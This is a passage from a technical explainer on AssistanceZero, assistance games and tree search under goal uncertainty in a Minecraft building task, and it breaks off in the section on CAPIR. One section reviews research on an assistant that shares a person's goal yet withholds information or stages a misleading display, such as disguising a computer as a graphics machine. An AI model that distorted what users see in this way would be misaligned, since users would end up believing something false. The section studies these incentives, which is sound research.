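# AssistanceZero: tree search under uncertainty about a person's goal in the Minecraft building assistance game

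## The Minecraft building game and what the assistant has to work out

AssistanceZero is an algorithm for training an AI assistant to help a person with a task when only that person knows the goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *AssistanceZero*, along with a test environment called the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), in which the task is to build a house. The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

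In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues object that the people judging can be fooled, and that the method gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about what a user wants. Their alternative, the assistance game, treats the user as a second player who shares the assistant's goal and knows more about it. Earlier researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than twenty possible goals.

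One of the group's published videos shows the building game. A person is building a stone house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. The person's screen shows the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the landscape. The assistant works in the same world but can't see the blueprint, and it has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps break the others. The two exchange no messages, so the assistant has to work out the correction from that one broken block.

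### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share one reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The game has a set of states $S$. In the building game, a state consists of the current arrangement of blocks, the players' positions and what they carry. The human chooses actions from a set $A^H$, and the assistant chooses from a set $A^R$. The true goal, or reward parameter, $\theta$ belongs to a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. In the building game, $\theta$ is the finished house, represented as a grid of blocks. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later reward count for less.

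At the start, chance draws a first state and a goal from a fixed distribution $p(s_1,\theta)$. At every step both players act at once, both receive the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on the two actions. The human's policy, $\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$, gives the probability of each action in view of the state and the goal. The assistant's policy, $\pi_R(a^R\mid h_t)$, has to make do with the history $h_t$, the sequence of states and of both players' actions up to the present. What the pair achieves together is the joint expected return,

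$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything left to chance, including the goal.

The history matters because the human's actions are evidence. A person who wants low walls behaves differently from a person who wants high ones, and an assistant can use the difference to form a goal belief: a probability distribution over possible goals, given everything seen so far. If the assistant knew the human's policy, Bayes' rule would give the update after each human action,

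$$p(\theta\mid h_{t+1})\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid h_t)\,\pi_H(a^H_t\mid s_t,\theta).$$

As an invented example, suppose the walls are four blocks high, and the assistant's belief is split evenly between a house with three-block walls and one with four-block walls. A person who wants three-block walls breaks a top block on a given step with probability 0.20, while a person who wants four-block walls does so by accident with probability 0.01. When a top block breaks, the belief in three-block walls rises from 0.50 to 0.20/0.21, or about 0.95. If the probability of an accident were 0.10, the same broken block would raise it only to 0.67. The belief therefore depends on the person's assumed habits as much as on what the person did. The assistant learns nothing new about the goal from its own moves, since they depend only on the history it already has.

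To train an assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues hold the human's policy fixed. This makes the human part of the environment and turns the two-player game into a decision problem for the assistant alone. They take this equivalence from Shah and colleagues (2020). The resulting problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts step by step while part of the state, here the human's goal $\theta$, stays hidden. POMDPs are computationally intractable in general.

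A best response is the assistant policy that earns the most shared reward with one fixed human policy. It can start helping before it knows the goal. If every plausible house needs the same hole in the ground, the assistant can start digging. If the next useful block depends on something still unknown, it may do better to wait for more evidence. During training, a program called a human model stands in for the person, so an assistant that is a best response to an inaccurate model may serve a real person poorly. The simplest data-based way to make a human model is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a model to copy recorded human actions. To train the assistant, the researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when they have led to more reward and does not plan ahead.

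### The building world

MBAG is a simplified Minecraft that runs about a hundred times faster than the real game and can connect to it when people play. The study uses a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells (1,100 in total), and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. On each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type in a chosen cell.

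Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible actions at over 20,000, but moving, placing and breaking account for only about 12,100. The larger figure seems to include handing blocks to the other player, an action that the network's output layer has room for but that belongs to a different version of the game. Most actions are impossible at any given moment because players have a limited reach and can't break air.

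An episode lasts at most 1,500 steps and ends early if the house is complete. Both players have unlimited blocks. In the other version, they must collect materials from a "palette" at one side of the grid, so an assistant can be useful by fetching them, whatever the house looks like. The group chose the unlimited version because it makes helping harder by removing this option.

The houses in MBAG come from an earlier Facebook AI project. *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019) describes that project's system for building Minecraft assistants that talk with players by text chat. Researchers asked study participants to build any house they liked and recorded the results. MBAG uses the houses but not the chat. Each goal must have a one-cell gap on every side, so a house can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8. MBAG's developers shrank larger houses to fit if they were no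 more than twice the permitted size. They also used separate sets of houses for training and testing, so that an assistant could not do well in the tests by remembering particular buildings.

Ten block types in 576 cells would allow $10^{576}$ arrangements, and Laidlaw and colleagues give the number of possible goals as about $10^{400}$, which is too many for any program to list and rule out one at a time. The goals in the study varied less than this number suggests, because they all came from one collection of houses that people had built. Such houses tend to have regular walls, floors and roofs, so a few blocks can be enough to predict much of the rest. The assistant needs to know very little about the house to dig out a foundation, but it needs specific information to get the final decorations right.

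The assistant has to learn the person's goal by watching them build. For each cell, its network receives a record of which player last placed or broke a block there. The players cannot chat or point at things, so the nearest the assistant can come to asking a clarifying question is to place a block and see whether the person leaves it standing. The same restriction applied when the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, with one as the helper.

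### What the reward pays for

The reward measures progress towards the house. Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the edit distance between the present state and the goal, meaning the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn one into the other. The reward for a step is the fall in that distance:

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta),$$

where $s'$ is the state after both players have acted. Laidlaw and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would punish progress. This must be a slip, because they go on to explain that a correct place or break action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

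Another inconsistency is harder to resolve. If a player puts wood in a cell that should hold stone, the main text counts this as an incorrect placement, with a reward of −1. The appendix on training, however, gives the reward for a wrong block type as 0. The definition of edit distance supports −1. An empty cell that needs stone is one action away from being correct, while a cell with wood in it is two away, because someone has to break the wood before placing the stone.

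The released code offers a hint in the same direction. The instructions on PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* page list folders of recorded human games with "place_wrong_reward_-1" in their names. But those folders hold data for the human models, so their names do not establish which value was used to train the assistants. The published definition implies −1, although the training runs may have used 0. If placing a wrong block earned 0, breaking it would also have to earn 0. Otherwise, a player could gain points indefinitely by placing and breaking the same wrong block.

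Under the published definition, the rewards have a simple sum. Without discounting, the distance after each step cancels against the distance before the next one:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[d(s_t,\theta)-d(s_{t+1},\theta)\bigr]=d(s_1,\theta)-d(s_{T+1},\theta).$$

The total depends only on the first and last distances. If the pair finishes the house, the total equals the amount of work required at the start, regardless of who did it. An assistant that did nothing while the person built everything would earn as much as one that built half the house, provided the person finished before the episode ended.

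An assistant can raise the return by speeding up the building. Suppose a house is missing four blocks and each player can place at most one block per step. With $\gamma=0.95$, the discount factor used in training, a person working alone earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86, or about 3.71. If the assistant also places a block on each step, the pair earns 2 on the first step and 1.90 on the second, for a total of 3.90. If the assistant places all four blocks while the person rests, the return is 3.71, the same as when the person works alone.

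The reward does not penalize human effort. The assistant's help still saves the person work, because two builders are faster than one and the person doesn't need to place blocks the assistant has already placed. A main measure of success in the experiments is the number of place and break actions the human takes, but the assistants were not trained to reduce that number directly. The discount is also steep for an episode of 1,500 steps. A correct block placed about fourteen steps from now counts for half as much as one placed now, and one placed a hundred steps from now counts for less than one per cent as much.

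### Tree search and AlphaZero

When a single builder can see the blueprint, AlphaZero can handle the task with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which plans by simulating many possible futures and giving more simulations to the promising ones. The search grows a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action. Each simulation starts from the current situation and follows branches until it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree. It adds this situation as a new node and estimates the reward still to come from there. Then it goes back up the path, combining the estimate with the rewards along the way to update the average score of every action it took.

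At each node the search has to choose between actions that have looked good so far and actions it has hardly tried. AlphaZero picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the action's average score, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The term $\pi(a\mid s)$ comes from a neural network with two output branches, or heads. The policy head gives each action a probability before any search, and the value head estimates future reward at a new node.

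For example, suppose the builder can step left, towards a corner missing one block, or right, towards a wall missing a dozen. The policy head, still poorly trained, gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. Scores range from 0 to 1, and $c$ is 1. After four simulations, the search has tried left three times, with an average score of 0.5, and right once, with a score of 0.6. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.7 × 2/4 = 0.85 for left and 0.6 + 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.90 for right, so the fifth simulation goes right. If it scores 0.8, the average for right rises to 0.7, and the sixth simulation also goes right. After a hundred simulations, the search might have gone right 75 times, even though the policy head gave left the higher probability, and the builder would then most likely step right.

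Those counts also become training data. AlphaZero adjusts the policy head to give probabilities closer to 25 and 75 per cent in that situation, and moves the value head's estimate towards the reward the builder went on to collect. The improved network then guides a new round of play, in which the searches start from better guesses and produce better training targets. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a solo builder this way, with a hundred simulations per move. When they tested it alone on 1,000 houses, with the goal visible, it completed nearly all of the building work within ten minutes of game time. PPO did too, so building a house in this world is not the hard part when the goal is known.

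Planning becomes hard when the program can't see the blueprint and a second player is also building. For every action it simulates, AlphaZero needs the reward and the situation that follows. In chess, the rules determine who has won, and the program can choose the opponent's replies itself because the opponent wants the opposite result. A program building alone can check each block against the blueprint, and nobody else changes the world. An assistant that simulates placing a stone at the corner of a wall can't determine the reward or the next situation. The stone earns +1 in some houses and −1 in others, and the next situation depends partly on what the person does during the same step, which in turn depends on the house that only the person can see.

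## What theory says about planning when the goal is hidden

If the assistant assumes the person wants a particular house and has a model of how people build, it can estimate the missing reward, predict the person's next move, and run the simulation. Theorists had studied this way of planning and its drawbacks for years before AssistanceZero.

### Folding the person into the environment

Suppose the human follows a fixed policy. When the assistant takes action $a^R$ in state $s$, the probability of seeing the human do $a^H$ and the world move to $s'$ is

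$$P(s',a^H\mid s,\theta,a^R)=\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R),$$

where $T$ gives the chances of each next state once both players have acted. This is the step behind Shah and colleagues' reduction of the game to a POMDP. The full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, in which $\theta$ never changes during an episode, and the human's actions serve as observations.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from cooking. A human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato), and a robot that doesn't know which helps prepare the ingredients. If the human considers only the recipe and what is already on the counter, the robot can treat each tomato the human picks up like a sensor reading. But the human might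 reach for a tomato early because the robot will then guess soup. Then the human's behaviour depends on the robot's plans, and the equation above no longer describes a fixed environment.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied the version with a fixed human and called it a "hidden-goal Markov decision process". It consists of a set of ordinary planning problems that share the same states, with one problem for each goal. The assistant faces one of these problems, drawn at random, without knowing which, so it has to choose actions that do well on average over the problems it might be in.

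### How hard it is to plan perfectly

Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether any assistant policy for a given game can reach a target average reward in a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself contains no chance events. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists expect them to take exponential time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had proved in 1987 that planning in POMDPs in general is PSPACE-complete, so knowing that only the goal is hidden does not make planning easier in the worst case.

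The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a formula made of several clauses, and two sides take turns setting its variables to true or false. The person secretly picks one clause as the goal and, on their turns, sets variables by tossing a coin. The assistant sets the rest and earns a reward of 1 if the chosen clause comes out true. It can be certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true however the coins land, and deciding whether it can is known to be PSPACE-complete.

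In this game, the person's moves reveal nothing about the goal until the end, when it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases "pathological" compared with realistic ones. In Minecraft, a person laying a row of stone blocks reveals a good deal about the goal. If computer scientists are right about PSPACE, the theorem rules out a fast method that plans perfectly in every hidden-goal problem. A fast method could still plan well in most of them, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular game.

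Such complexity results also measure computation relative to the size of the problem's description, which includes a list of the goals. The building game has too many possible houses to list, so a method that is fast by this measure may never finish in the game.

### When a good guess is nearly as good as a plan

Fern and colleagues also found a class of problems in which a very simple assistant does almost as well as one that knows the goal. In a "helper action" problem, the assistant makes one suggestion before each of the person's moves, such as opening a door or offering a shortcut to a folder. The person always takes a suggestion that suits the goal, and the pair then earns a point. A bad suggestion has no penalty, and the person carries on as before.

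The simple assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done so far. It suggests the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start. It never plans ahead or acts to gain information.

Each rejected suggestion removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the suggestion suited half or more of it, the rejection eliminates all of those goals. If it suited less than half, then the action the person took instead can't have suited more, or the assistant would have suggested that one, so less than half survives. After $n$ mistakes at most $2^{-n}$ of the original probability is left, and the true goal is always part of what is left. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

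$$n\le -\log_2 p(\theta).$$

With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most ten bad suggestions, however long the task lasts. On average, the number of mistakes is no greater than the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures in bits how unpredictable the goal is. If the assistant starts from the wrong distribution, the bound rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed distribution is from the true one. No assistant could do much better in general, because Fern and colleagues constructed a problem in which every policy makes at least half as many mistakes as the bound for equally likely goals.

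For $10^{400}$ equally likely houses, the bound is about 1,329 mistakes, which is a weak guarantee in an episode of at most 1,500 steps. Real houses are much more predictable, so their entropy is lower. But the building game violates the theorem's conditions, because a misplaced block loses a point under the published reward and someone has to use a step to break it.

Perfect planning remains PSPACE-complete, and so intractable, even in helper-action problems, but a rule that fits in a sentence comes provably close to the best possible result. Fern and colleagues concluded that people's goals often become clear so quickly that an assistant has little need to act just to gain information. In their experiments, looking further ahead improved results slightly but took much more computation. These findings give reason to doubt that an assistant needs much search, but only experiments in a particular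 game can settle whether it does.

### When the person plans too

So far the human's policy has been fixed. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked which pair of policies would be best if the human could also adapt. Finding this joint optimum looks much harder, because problems in which several players hold private information and share a reward are in general NEXP-complete. For problems this hard, even checking a guessed answer can take exponential time.

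Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the assistance game is easier than this, because $\theta$ is the only private information. They imagined a coordinator who sees everything that both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich and a tomato if you want soup". The human applies the rule to the true goal, and the coordinator uses the resulting action to update a belief about the goal. The coordinator is the only decision-maker, so the problem is a POMDP, with $|S|\times|\Theta|$ hidden states. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the history only through the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal.

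At every step, the coordinator must choose among $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\times|A^R|$ combinations of a rule for the human and an action for the robot, a number that grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. In the cooking example, each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing, so two recipes give $4^2\times4=64$ combinations, and ten recipes would give more than four million. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor with a faster planner that works out the human's best action directly. The reduction also assumes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, that both players can be programmed to follow an agreed policy, which isn't possible when one of them is a person.

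Their example of paperclips and staples shows what a human and a robot can gain when the human adapts. The human values paperclips at $\theta$ each and staples at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mixture. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A person with $\theta=0.49$ very slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, this person makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below a half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Making one of each gives a higher total than making two of the preferred item whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

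The robot in this example plays a best response to a human who acts alone, but the human then does better by no longer acting alone. AssistanceZero looks only for a best response to a given human model and doesn't search for signals that the two players might agree on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will start to choose actions for their teaching value. If a player did this in the building game, their actions would differ from the predictions of any human model that didn't include such teaching, and the assistant might misinterpret them.

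### What a single block can reveal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a case in which this limitation prevents the person from steering the assistant at all. A human and a robot are building one of two four-block Tetris shapes and have already stacked one block on another. They need two more blocks at the side to complete the wide shape, or one at the side and one on top to complete the tall shape. The human places the third block and the robot places the last.

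The robot takes the human's move purely as a step in the task. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place the block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place either block first, and the robot assumes that they choose at random. Let $b$ be the robot's initial belief in the wide shape. After a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b\times1}{b\times1+(1-b)\times\frac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

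A belief that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.67, but one that starts at 0.2 rises only to 0.33, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts the last block on top. The person could place the third block on top instead, but that would convince the robot that the tall shape is the goal, and it would finish that shape with a block at the side. If the starting belief is below one third, the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes one who never makes a mistake.

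The ceiling disappears if the robot expects the human to choose an informative move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this expectation in stages. They start with the robot just described, but let it choose its reply with some randomness, favouring whichever action looks better. They then work out what a human would do when facing that robot. With a starting belief of 0.2 and a moderate amount of randomness (the parameter $\beta^R$ set to 1), the robot answers a side block with another side block about 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block about 12 per cent of the time. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1. A person who wants the tall shape can expect about 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side, so they start on top. A person who wants the wide shape still does better at the side. Each move now points to one shape, so a robot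 that expects this behaviour becomes certain after one block.

Three conditions have to hold for the result:

- Different goals must lead to different best moves, with no overlap.
- The signal must be free, meaning that the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- The human must choose the best move without error, a limit that real people only approach.

The signal also depends on the randomness in the imagined robot. If that robot always chose the better-looking reply, a person who wanted the tall shape would get it after either move, so they would have no reason to prefer one and their choice would carry no information about their goal.

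The approach can also backfire. Suppose the robot starts with a correct belief of 0.2 that the person wants the wide shape, but the person doesn't signal. A robot that takes moves at face value fails only when the person wants the wide shape, which is 20 per cent of the time. A robot that expects a signal fails when the person wants the tall shape but starts at the side, which is 40 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers had raised this kind of worry, but reply that a robot that responds strongly to a person's moves gives the person more control over the outcome, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. That argument is good for users who learn how the robot reacts, but weaker for first-time users. The paper's own test is a calculation on the same block example, without human players.

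In the building game, a single move can't identify the house, because there are far more possible houses than moves. But the person will make many more moves and can break a wrong block. If each new block doubled the odds of the true goal, as the side block does here, a belief of 0.2 in that goal would pass 0.5 after three blocks. The ceiling is therefore a reason to be careful about acting early on a strong initial belief, but it doesn't limit what an assistant can learn over a whole episode.

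### Learning a code together

People and assistants might develop useful signals through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The preference can change between rounds, but the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance.

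They designed learning algorithms for both players and compared the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. The algorithms are guaranteed to approach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of that amount. The total shortfall from this level over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on this average takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds.

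Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than $1-1/e$, unless the complexity classes RP and NP, which computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. Their proof starts from a classic covering problem, which is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. In the matching assistance game, each item is a preference, each set is an action for the assistant, and the human has only $k$ signals. The pair scores when the assistant picks a set that contains the human's preference. Finding the best code therefore means finding the best $k$ sets, and guaranteeing more than $1-1/e$ of the best possible coverage is known to be intractable.

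In the same one-round game, a best response to a known human policy is easy to compute. For each human action, the assistant calculates how likely each preference is and picks the response with the highest average reward. The only hard part is designing the code by which the human's actions signal preferences. This partly supports AssistanceZero's choice to hold the human policy fixed, but over many steps, computing the best response becomes the PSPACE-complete problem that Fern and colleagues described.

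The guarantees do not apply to the building game. The algorithms' running time grows polynomially with the number of preferences, which is far too slow for $10^{400}$ houses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave long interactions with a single fixed preference, such as building one house, to future work. If the preferences can change in response to how the pair plays, and the human has fewer signals than there are preferences, no learning algorithm can keep the average shortfall from the best pair near zero. With two signals and three preferences, the shortfall can be at least one sixth of a point per round.

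### Whether a shared goal removes the incentive to deceive

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception. An assistant trained on human approval can gain by hiding its errors, but one that earns the human's true reward gains nothing by creating a false impression of success. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) tested this idea mathematically in games where the human can't see everything. They asked when an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would still choose an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world.

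One of their examples favours assistance games. An assistant installs a piece of software, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the human does better to skip it and get 0. The best assistant switches the log on to reveal its failures, so the human runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. More generally, Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies never withholds information in this way.

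The result changes when the assistant has private knowledge and no way to share it. Suppose a human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. The assistant's best option is to remove the incompatible versions, and few users would object to that.

In another, more troubling example, a human is choosing between two computers that both specialize in ordinary processing. The assistant will later choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics processors, and it doesn't know which the human prefers. Its best response can be to make one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watch what the human picks. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs on average. Real users rarely know an assistant's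 policy, and someone who trusted this display would believe something false.

Human error can also make it worthwhile to withhold information. In a third example, a person chooses between two command options, one worth either 1 or 7 and the other worth nothing. A manual page gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With the model's rationality parameter set to 1, people earn about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant shows the summary.

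In all these cases the assistant withholds information for the human's benefit. A truly shared reward removes the incentive to mislead people against their own interests, but the assistant can still have reasons to hide or distort what they see. In the examples of the software list and the two computers, free communication between the two sides removes those reasons in theory. Emmons and colleagues note, though, that communication takes effort and that the two sides may misunderstand each other, and their proof assumes a human who chooses optimally. The incentive that comes from human error exists even when neither side has private knowledge. In the formal version of the building game, the human sees the whole state and the assistant has no private knowledge, so the assistant can't hide anything and experiments in that game can't test the claim about deception.

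## Earlier planners that searched over a person's possible goals

Finding a perfect plan takes too long when the goal is hidden and the problem is large, so researchers built planners that sample a limited number of possibilities and search only those. The technique came from two general-purpose algorithms, POMCP and BAMCP. Several groups then used it, or a simpler method, in programs that help a person.

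### POMCP and its tree of histories

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which adapts Monte Carlo tree search to problems where part of the state is hidden. Each node in an ordinary search tree represents a state, but a program without access to the whole state can't determine which node it has reached. POMCP's nodes therefore represent histories of actions and observations, which the program can record. In the building game, one such history might be "wait, see the person place stone, place stone".

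The program also keeps a set of particles, each a complete guess at the hidden state. If 300 out of 1,000 particles contain a house with low walls, the program assigns low walls a probability of 0.3. To plan, it needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, but it doesn't need formulas for the probabilities inside the simulator.

At the start of each simulation, the program draws one particle at random and treats it as the true state for that simulation. It then moves down the tree as in ordinary tree search, except that the simulator's observation determines which branch follows each action. When it reaches a new history, it continues with a simple policy, such as random moves, to estimate the remaining reward. It also stores a copy of the simulated state at each history it passed.

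To choose an action $a$ after history $h$, the program picks the one with the highest value of

$$V(ha)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}},$$

where $V(ha)$ is the action's average reward so far. As in AlphaZero's formula, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets the weight on exploration, but no neural network guides the choice.

When the time is up, the program takes the action with the highest average. Suppose it waits, and the person places stone. The node for that history becomes the new root, and the program discards the branches that didn't happen. The states that earlier simulations stored at that node become the new particles. If there are too few, the program picks an old particle, runs the real action through the simulator, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one. This filtering approximates Bayes' rule, because guesses that make the real observation likely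 survive more often.

Silver and Veness proved that if the belief at the root is correct, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. The bias at a history visited $N$ times shrinks in proportion to $(\log N)/N$. The theorem doesn't establish how good the plan is after a few thousand simulations. A finite set of particles also only approximates the belief, and after a long history there may be no particle left that fits what happened, a failure known as particle deprivation.

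Battleship, one of Silver and Veness's test problems, resembles the building game in that the hidden information is a fixed arrangement on a grid. There are about $10^{18}$ states, and the player fires at one cell at a time. On average, POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner than random firing did. To avoid running out of particles, Silver and Veness wrote rules that made new particles by altering existing ones, for example by swapping two ships of different sizes or moving a few ships to new legal positions. The tree added little here, since a simpler program that ran simulations for each possible shot without building a tree did almost as well.

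The tree mattered more in a version of Pac-Man that has about $10^{56}$ states and lets the player sense only what is nearby. Without any hints about good moves, POMCP scored 260 on average, twice as much as simulations without a tree. A huge number of states therefore doesn't by itself make the method fail.

### BAMCP and the cost of updating beliefs

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, considered an agent that sees the whole state but doesn't know the rules for how the world changes. The agent has a probability distribution over possible rules and updates that distribution as it acts. To plan well, it has to weigh immediate reward against what it could learn and use later.

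The Bayes-adaptive formulation handles this by making the history part of the state. If $m$ is one possible set of rules, the probability of the next state is an average over all of them, weighted by the belief after history $h$:

$$P(s'\mid s,h,a)=\int P_m(s'\mid s,a)\,p(m\mid h)\,dm.$$

The agent can now treat the problem as an ordinary one with known probabilities, and an action that brings useful information gets credit for the reward that the information later makes possible. The assistance game has the same form if the person is treated as part of the environment. The person's goal determines how they will act, so an assistant that doesn't know the goal can't be sure how its environment will change.

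A straightforward tree search on this enlarged problem has to recompute the belief at every node, because each simulated history contains different evidence. This is fast for a few simple kinds of belief and very slow for others. In one of Guez and colleagues' tests, an agent collects rewards on an infinite grid where each row and column has its own hidden tendency to contain them. A single belief update there requires a long run of random sampling, and a search may visit thousands of nodes before each move.

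BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning) avoids these updates with root sampling, which Guez and colleagues took from POMCP. The program draws one set of rules from the current belief at the start of each simulation and uses it until the simulation ends. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule only at the root, after real events.

They added lazy sampling, which draws only the parts of the rules that a simulation uses. If a simulation never enters the east wing of a maze, the planner doesn't have to sample the walls there. In one maze this made the planner 35 times faster. On the infinite grid it was necessary, because a complete sample would contain infinitely many numbers.

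Guez and colleagues proved that, with unlimited simulations, BAMCP's estimates converge to the best values available to an agent with the same initial belief, up to a chosen numerical precision. They acknowledged that this kind of search can go wrong for a long time if the best plan starts with a series of moves that look unpromising.

BAMCP was tested on a standard maze with 264 states and three flags to collect. Over 20,000 steps, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, it earned 965 on average. SBOSS, which merges several sampled models into one optimistic model, earned 671, and BFS3, another tree search, earned 241. BFS3 relies on upper bounds for the reward, which stay too high until the tree is as deep as the solution is long. BAMCP can use a successful path as soon as one simulation finds it.

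### Root sampling with three houses

A program can skip the belief updates inside the tree and still plan as if it had made them. An invented example shows why. Three houses fit what the person has built so far, and they differ only at one corner, where house A has stone, house B has wood and house C has a gap. The assistant gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. It has two steps left, in which it can place one block and can't break any. A correct block earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and any reward on the second step is multiplied by 0.95.

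During the first step the person will either extend a row of stone or do something else. The human model gives a probability of 0.8 for extending the row if the goal is A, 0.2 if it is B, and 0.1 if it is C. Now take 1,000 simulations in which the assistant begins by waiting:

| House drawn at the root | Simulations | Person extends the row | Person does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stone corner) | 500 | 400 | 100 |
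| B (wooden corner) | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| C (gap) | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 | 520 |

Of the 480 simulations that reach the node "row extended", 400 (83 per cent) contain house A. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, $0.5\times0.8/0.48$, but the program gets it without applying the rule, because simulations with house A were more likely to follow that branch. Placing stone at this node earns about 0.67 on average. At the other node no block is more likely right than wrong, so the assistant does best to leave the corner alone. Waiting is worth $0.95\times0.48\times0.67$, or about 0.30. Placing stone immediately is right half the time and worth 0 on average, so the assistant waits.

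The sorting works only if the search chooses the assistant's actions without using the sampled house. Otherwise it would place stone in every simulation with house A and wood in every simulation with house B, and it would calculate the value of waiting as $0.95\times(0.5+0.3)=0.76$. The real assistant could not achieve that value, because it would still be unsure which house was right.

### CAPIR and the sidekick that asks questions

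This overestimate is built into CAPIR (Collaborative Action Planning with Intention Recognition), a system for computer-controlled helpers in games. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) tested it in Collaborative Ghostbuster, where a human player has to shoot three ghosts in a maze and a dog helps by rounding them up. Because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of ghosts, they split the game into subtasks with one ghost each and solved every subtask in advance.

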